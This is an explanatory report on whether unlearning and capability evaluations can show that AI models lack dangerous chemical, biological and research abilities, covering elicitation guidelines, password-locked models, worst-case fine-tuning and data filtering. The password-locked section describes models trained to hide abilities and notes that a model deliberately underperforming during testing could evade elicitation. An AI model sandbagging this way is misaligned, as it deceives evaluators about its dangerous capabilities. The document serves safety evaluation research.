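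1 − e^(−c × σ² × T)

Here σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. When relearning has reversed 99 per cent of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 4.5 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Minor component unlearning therefore ignores the dominant directions when calculating what to change.

Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. They added their method to one that makes the outputs of certain layers unlike the originals, and to an earlier technique called CIR, which also filters out dominant directions. The table gives accuracy on the group of facts held out from retraining:

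| Facts | Original model | Basic method, after retraining | With CIR | With CIR and minor components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 57.6% | 55.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 58.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

The figures in the last column are close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model learned these facts during pretraining. Its MMLU score fell only from 65.1 per cent to about 64. Most of the improvement came from CIR. Without it, minor component unlearning reduced the recovered accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

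This is a large improvement on the recovery rates of 2024, but the test may be less sensitive to this method than to the older ones. Retraining on 628 facts can restore the other 157 only if it undoes something that all of them share. Minor component unlearning is designed to avoid the directions that facts share, so it could be hiding each fact separately. Deeb and Roger warned that their test might miss this. Facts hidden this way would produce the same near-guessing scores as facts removed from the weights.

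Researchers could investigate this by repeating the experiment with invented facts and a retrained reference, then fine-tuning both the unlearned model and the reference directly on the held-out facts. If the unlearned model learned them faster, it would probably still store something about them. They could also repeat the experiment in which Deeb and Roger taught facts to one half of a network and hid them with the other, this time using minor component unlearning. If retraining failed to recover facts known to be stored, the low scores on Llama 3.1 would be weak evidence of removal.

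## Ruling out a dangerous capability

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer may have to argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, usually without a forget set, a retrained reference or an agreed example of the ability in use. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 after concluding that the model could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model bases this conclusion largely on weaknesses that testers observed. The reliability of the conclusion therefore depends on how well the testers tried to overcome those weaknesses.

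### The structure of an inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), a team that included researchers at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, set out an argument of this kind for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start from the ways someone might use a model to cause harm, derive test tasks from them, choose the conditions for running the tasks, and connect the results to the claim that the model is safe enough. In simplified form:

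1. To cause the harm, people would need the model to do X.
2. A model that could do X would score at least T on the test tasks.
3. With the evaluators' best elicitation, the model scored s.
4. Nobody with access to the model could raise that score by more than m.
5. Since s + m is less than T, the model cannot do X for them.

The margin m allows for the elicitation gap, the difference between what the evaluators got from the model and what better elicitation would get. Anthropic's (2026) summary of tests on automating AI research gives figures that fit this pattern. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent on engineering problems that the company's staff had already solved, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85 per cent. The argument holds if the 85 per cent estimate is about right and better elicitation could not add 29 points to the model's score.

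Passing a test for a dangerous capability does not show that a model's weights lack a method for carrying out the dangerous task. A model whose weights contain none of the necessary facts may also still carry out the task after looking them up.

### What evaluators try

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines for the third and fourth steps. It recommends that evaluators aim for a score that reflects what a model could do after plausible improvements, because thieves or employees might fine-tune the model and users will try prompts the evaluators didn't think of. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model to fail only the test tasks.

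The evaluators first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools. They also let it reason in writing, run commands on a computer and manage tasks too long for its context. They then improve this set-up on practice tasks, run the real test on separate tasks, and read the record of every run that fell short. What they do next depends on the kind of failure:

| Failure | Example | Treatment |
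|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and continue or rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to improve it on the practice tasks, then accept the failures that remain |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it exhausts its token budget | Treat it as spurious, or improve it on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain |

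How evaluators classify failures can matter more than the raw score. Suppose a model completes 10 of 40 tasks, refuses 8, and fails 4 because of bugs and 18 through bad reasoning. Its raw score is 25 per cent, but it rises to 55 per cent if the evaluators count refusals and bugs as successes. METR's tests for a spurious failure are that an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, and that the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* acknowledges that evaluators may overestimate a model if they wrongly treat some failures as spurious, but overestimating a model is safer than underestimating it when the aim is to rule out an ability.

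METR also wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it. This is a good check on the fourth step because it relies on an actual attempt rather than an opinion about what others could achieve. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation using them or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as it expected.

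METR's companion protocol (2024) deals with random variation, which can be large even when the software always picks the most likely token. If a safety argument needs 95 per cent confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluators must run more tests or treat the model as above it. Otherwise a developer could benefit from running a small, noisy test.

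The protocol also shows how a modest improvement in elicitation can change a verdict. METR sorts tasks by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. Adding up the average success rates across the levels gives a total L, which METR converts into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

If better elicitation raises success by 10 percentage points at each of five levels, L rises by 0.5 and the horizon doubles. A model measured at 40 minutes would have a horizon of 80 minutes. METR judged in 2024 that models with measured horizons below one hour were unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. It set this limit very conservatively because of such uncertainties.

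### How much better elicitation adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways of improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and tools. It measured each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means a developer would have needed five times as much training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and some above 20, although fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The gains from two enhancements can't simply be multiplied, because both may correct the same mistakes. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Eli and Joel) also uses compute-equivalent gain for forecasts.

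METR later measured how much post-training enhancements improved GPT-4's performance as an agent. According to Pulse Augur's *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4*, OpenAI's further training had raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to prompts and tools then added a smaller improvement, which was not statistically significant. In more recent experiments by Morris and colleagues, full reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's average score on maths problems by about 15 points.

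The gap therefore depends heavily on what the developer has already done to the model. Someone who tests a model right after its original training should leave a wide margin, while METR's result suggests that a narrower one may be enough after competent fine-tuning. Opus 5.5 had already been through extensive further training, so its 29-point margin seems safer than it would if judged only against the 26-point gain. But these figures come from different tests, and thousands of users may find a gain over a year that a small team missed in a few weeks.

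### Testing the elicitors

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* tested whether fine-tuning would reveal a hidden ability by deliberately hiding abilities and then trying to recover them. The researchers trained a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming tests, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights imitated poor answers from Pythia-1B. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password on programming, maths, multiple-choice questions and explanations of mistakes in code.

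On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer provides so little information. Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords. This helps evaluators, who seldom have good examples of every part of a dangerous task.

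The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from the weaker Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama but often remained well below their own hidden ability, however many demonstrations they saw. The researchers say this weakens an early Anthropic evaluation, which tried to bring out Claude 3's abilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude.

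They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where evaluators can recognise a good answer but cannot write one. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each round and then trained on 64 of its best answers, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, but only if the locked model's visible answers were good enough. In maths, the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, and its answers were so poor that it found few correct solutions to learn from. When the researchers trained a model to output random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning recovered none of its ability.

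In these experiments, fine-tuning has high sensitivity when good demonstrations exist, but there may be none for abilities beyond those of any human expert. The researchers also caution that natural failures may differ from planted ones. A password is a simple switch, and the strong model had extra training on the same task, so its good answers may have been unusually easy to recover. Small models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. A model that deliberately underperforms during testing could be even harder to assess, because it might respond to the elicitation as well as to the questions.

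A few hundred demonstrations might teach an ordinary model the ability instead of eliciting it. The difference matters for deciding what the original weights stored, but much less for deciding whether to release the model, since anyone who can get the weights and the same demonstrations can produce the ability either way.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can fine-tune it without the developer's permission and nobody can recall it. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make it as dangerous as possible. It trained the model by reinforcement learning on biology tasks with web browsing and, separately, on computer-security challenges (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

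The fine-tuned models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss may have extended what open models could do in biology, but only slightly. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's fine-tuning test of gpt-oss is much stronger evidence than a test of the model as released, because few attackers have OpenAI's skill, data or computing power. It supports the claim that, with the methods of mid-2025, gpt-oss was less dangerous than o3, which OpenAI had already judged acceptable. If that judgement was wrong, the argument that gpt-oss is acceptable loses its support too. The result also doesn't show that the weights lack the relevant knowledge, and better fine-tuning methods may later elicit more from them.

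Anthropic also relies on comparisons for its smaller models. It used only automated tests to assess Claude Haiku 5.5's abilities in chemistry and biology, and concluded that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons because stronger models had not crossed it. But Haiku did better than the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, which was one part of one test. A model that is less capable overall may therefore not be less capable at every relevant step. Anthropic's stronger reason is that Haiku struggled with longer research tasks and with using those predictions in new designs.

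### Arguing from observed weaknesses

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise needed to make new ones. The company says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model reaches CB-1, so it treats Opus 5.5 as having that capability and applies the corresponding safeguards. It claims that the model does not reach CB-2.

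Anthropic had already reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, and that model's system card describes the evidence in more detail. For tests in which refusals would have lowered the scores, the company used an earlier version of the model with its safety training removed, though it still occasionally refused. Outside experts developed scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared its help to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third rated it 0.

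The wide range among three chemists suggests that the result depends on who asks and how. In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher than the generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Anthropic nevertheless placed the model below CB-2 because it produced few original ideas, was poor at judging strategy and the reliability of its own claims, and made errors that took expertise to notice.

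Not all of these look like real failures under METR's classification. The model tended to present optimistic plans but readily revised them when challenged, so a second model that challenged every plan might remove some of the weakness. The model also returned to the same design regardless of the prompt, which is better evidence of a real limit. Anthropic adds that some problems may be more pronounced in the version without safety training, which was chosen to avoid refusals. If so, testing that version may have understated the released model's judgement.

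Other critics dispute the argument's first step, the claim about what the harm requires. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that under the revised CB-2 threshold, a shortage of top experts is the only obstacle that counts. In his view, a well-funded state might succeed with less distinguished specialists, so a model could contribute to the harm without replacing top experts. This objection concerns whether Anthropic is testing for the right ability, so better elicitation would not answer it.

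### A trial with novices

The most direct way to test whether a model helps people is to give it to some of them and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 novices, run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, which was not a significant difference.

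These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could have missed even a large effect. If the models had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 30 per cent of the time. By the Bayesian rule, not finding one should change one's opinion only a little.

The intermediate results weakly suggest the opposite. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range for that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered the group slightly or helped it substantially.

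The result is also limited to novices using models from mid-2025. Novices may not know which questions to ask, and Anthropic's testers found that people who could challenge Mythos 5.1 were more likely to catch its errors. Experienced biologists might therefore gain more from the same model. Later models might also help novices more, by making fewer mistakes or prompting them for missing information. A developer could use the trial as evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but would need a new trial to support the same claim about a model released in late 2026.

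### Leaving the material out of training

All these arguments depend on the skill of whoever does the eliciting. A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text on dangerous biological topics from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering made the models much worse at answering questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

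The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safety methods applied after training had usually withstood no more than a few dozen steps, and filtering outperformed the ones the researchers tested by more than a factor of ten.

Filtering a subject out of the training data gives a stronger reason to believe that the weights lack it than a long list of failed prompts does. Many unlearned models have hidden knowledge that can be brought back, but a properly filtered model has to learn the material. The main risk is no longer that testers searched too weakly, but that the filter missed some documents. A larger model might also infer some of the missing facts from what remains, much as GPT-3.5 worked out that City 50337 was Paris from its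 distances to other cities.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use the missing information if it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A developer who relies on filtering therefore still has to test the model with the documents and tools that users could give it. Filtering also has limited effect on general abilities such as planning experiments or judging evidence, because a model can learn them from harmless science.

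### Whether the tests would show a sudden jump

The next model might abruptly acquire an ability that the latest one lacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not cross the CB-2 threshold. The results he quotes show a modest improvement. No team working with any model produced a plan that scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. However, graders estimated that the work of teams using Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for teams using Opus 5.5.

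Mowshowitz expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and doubts the present tests would reveal this in advance. He also wants Anthropic to specify what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. The case for Anthropic's approach is that it compares each model with the previous one, uses several kinds of test and tracks particular weaknesses. If those weaknesses shrink gradually, testers should notice when a model is approaching the threshold.

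Evaluators may miss a model's progress towards a dangerous capability if the task has several steps and one weak step conceals improvement in the others. Suppose a project needs five independent steps, and a model succeeds at four of them 90 per cent of the time and at the fifth 5 per cent of the time. It completes the whole project in about 3 per cent of attempts (0.9⁴ × 0.05). A new tool that raises success at the fifth step to 80 per cent would raise overall success to about 52 per cent, with no change in the weights. An evaluator who had measured each step would have known beforehand that the fifth was holding the model back, but one who had measured only complete projects would have recorded almost nothing except failures.

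*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes rules that would use such partial evidence. With a single final threshold, any missing piece is a reason to say that a model has not crossed it. If there were intermediate levels, developers would commit in advance to the results that trigger more caution, and would then have to justify not acting on them. In the five-step example, such levels could call for stronger safeguards once the model performed four steps reliably, though they would not predict the date of a jump.

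A threshold can also be hard to apply when the evidence is close to it. Anthropic's test for automated AI research depends partly on whether AI has produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz rejects the company's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Faster research is not necessarily the same as faster progress, so the estimate does not establish whether the model crossed the threshold. But if both sides accepted the estimate as the relevant measure, METR's 2024 protocol would require either more evidence or treating the model as having crossed.
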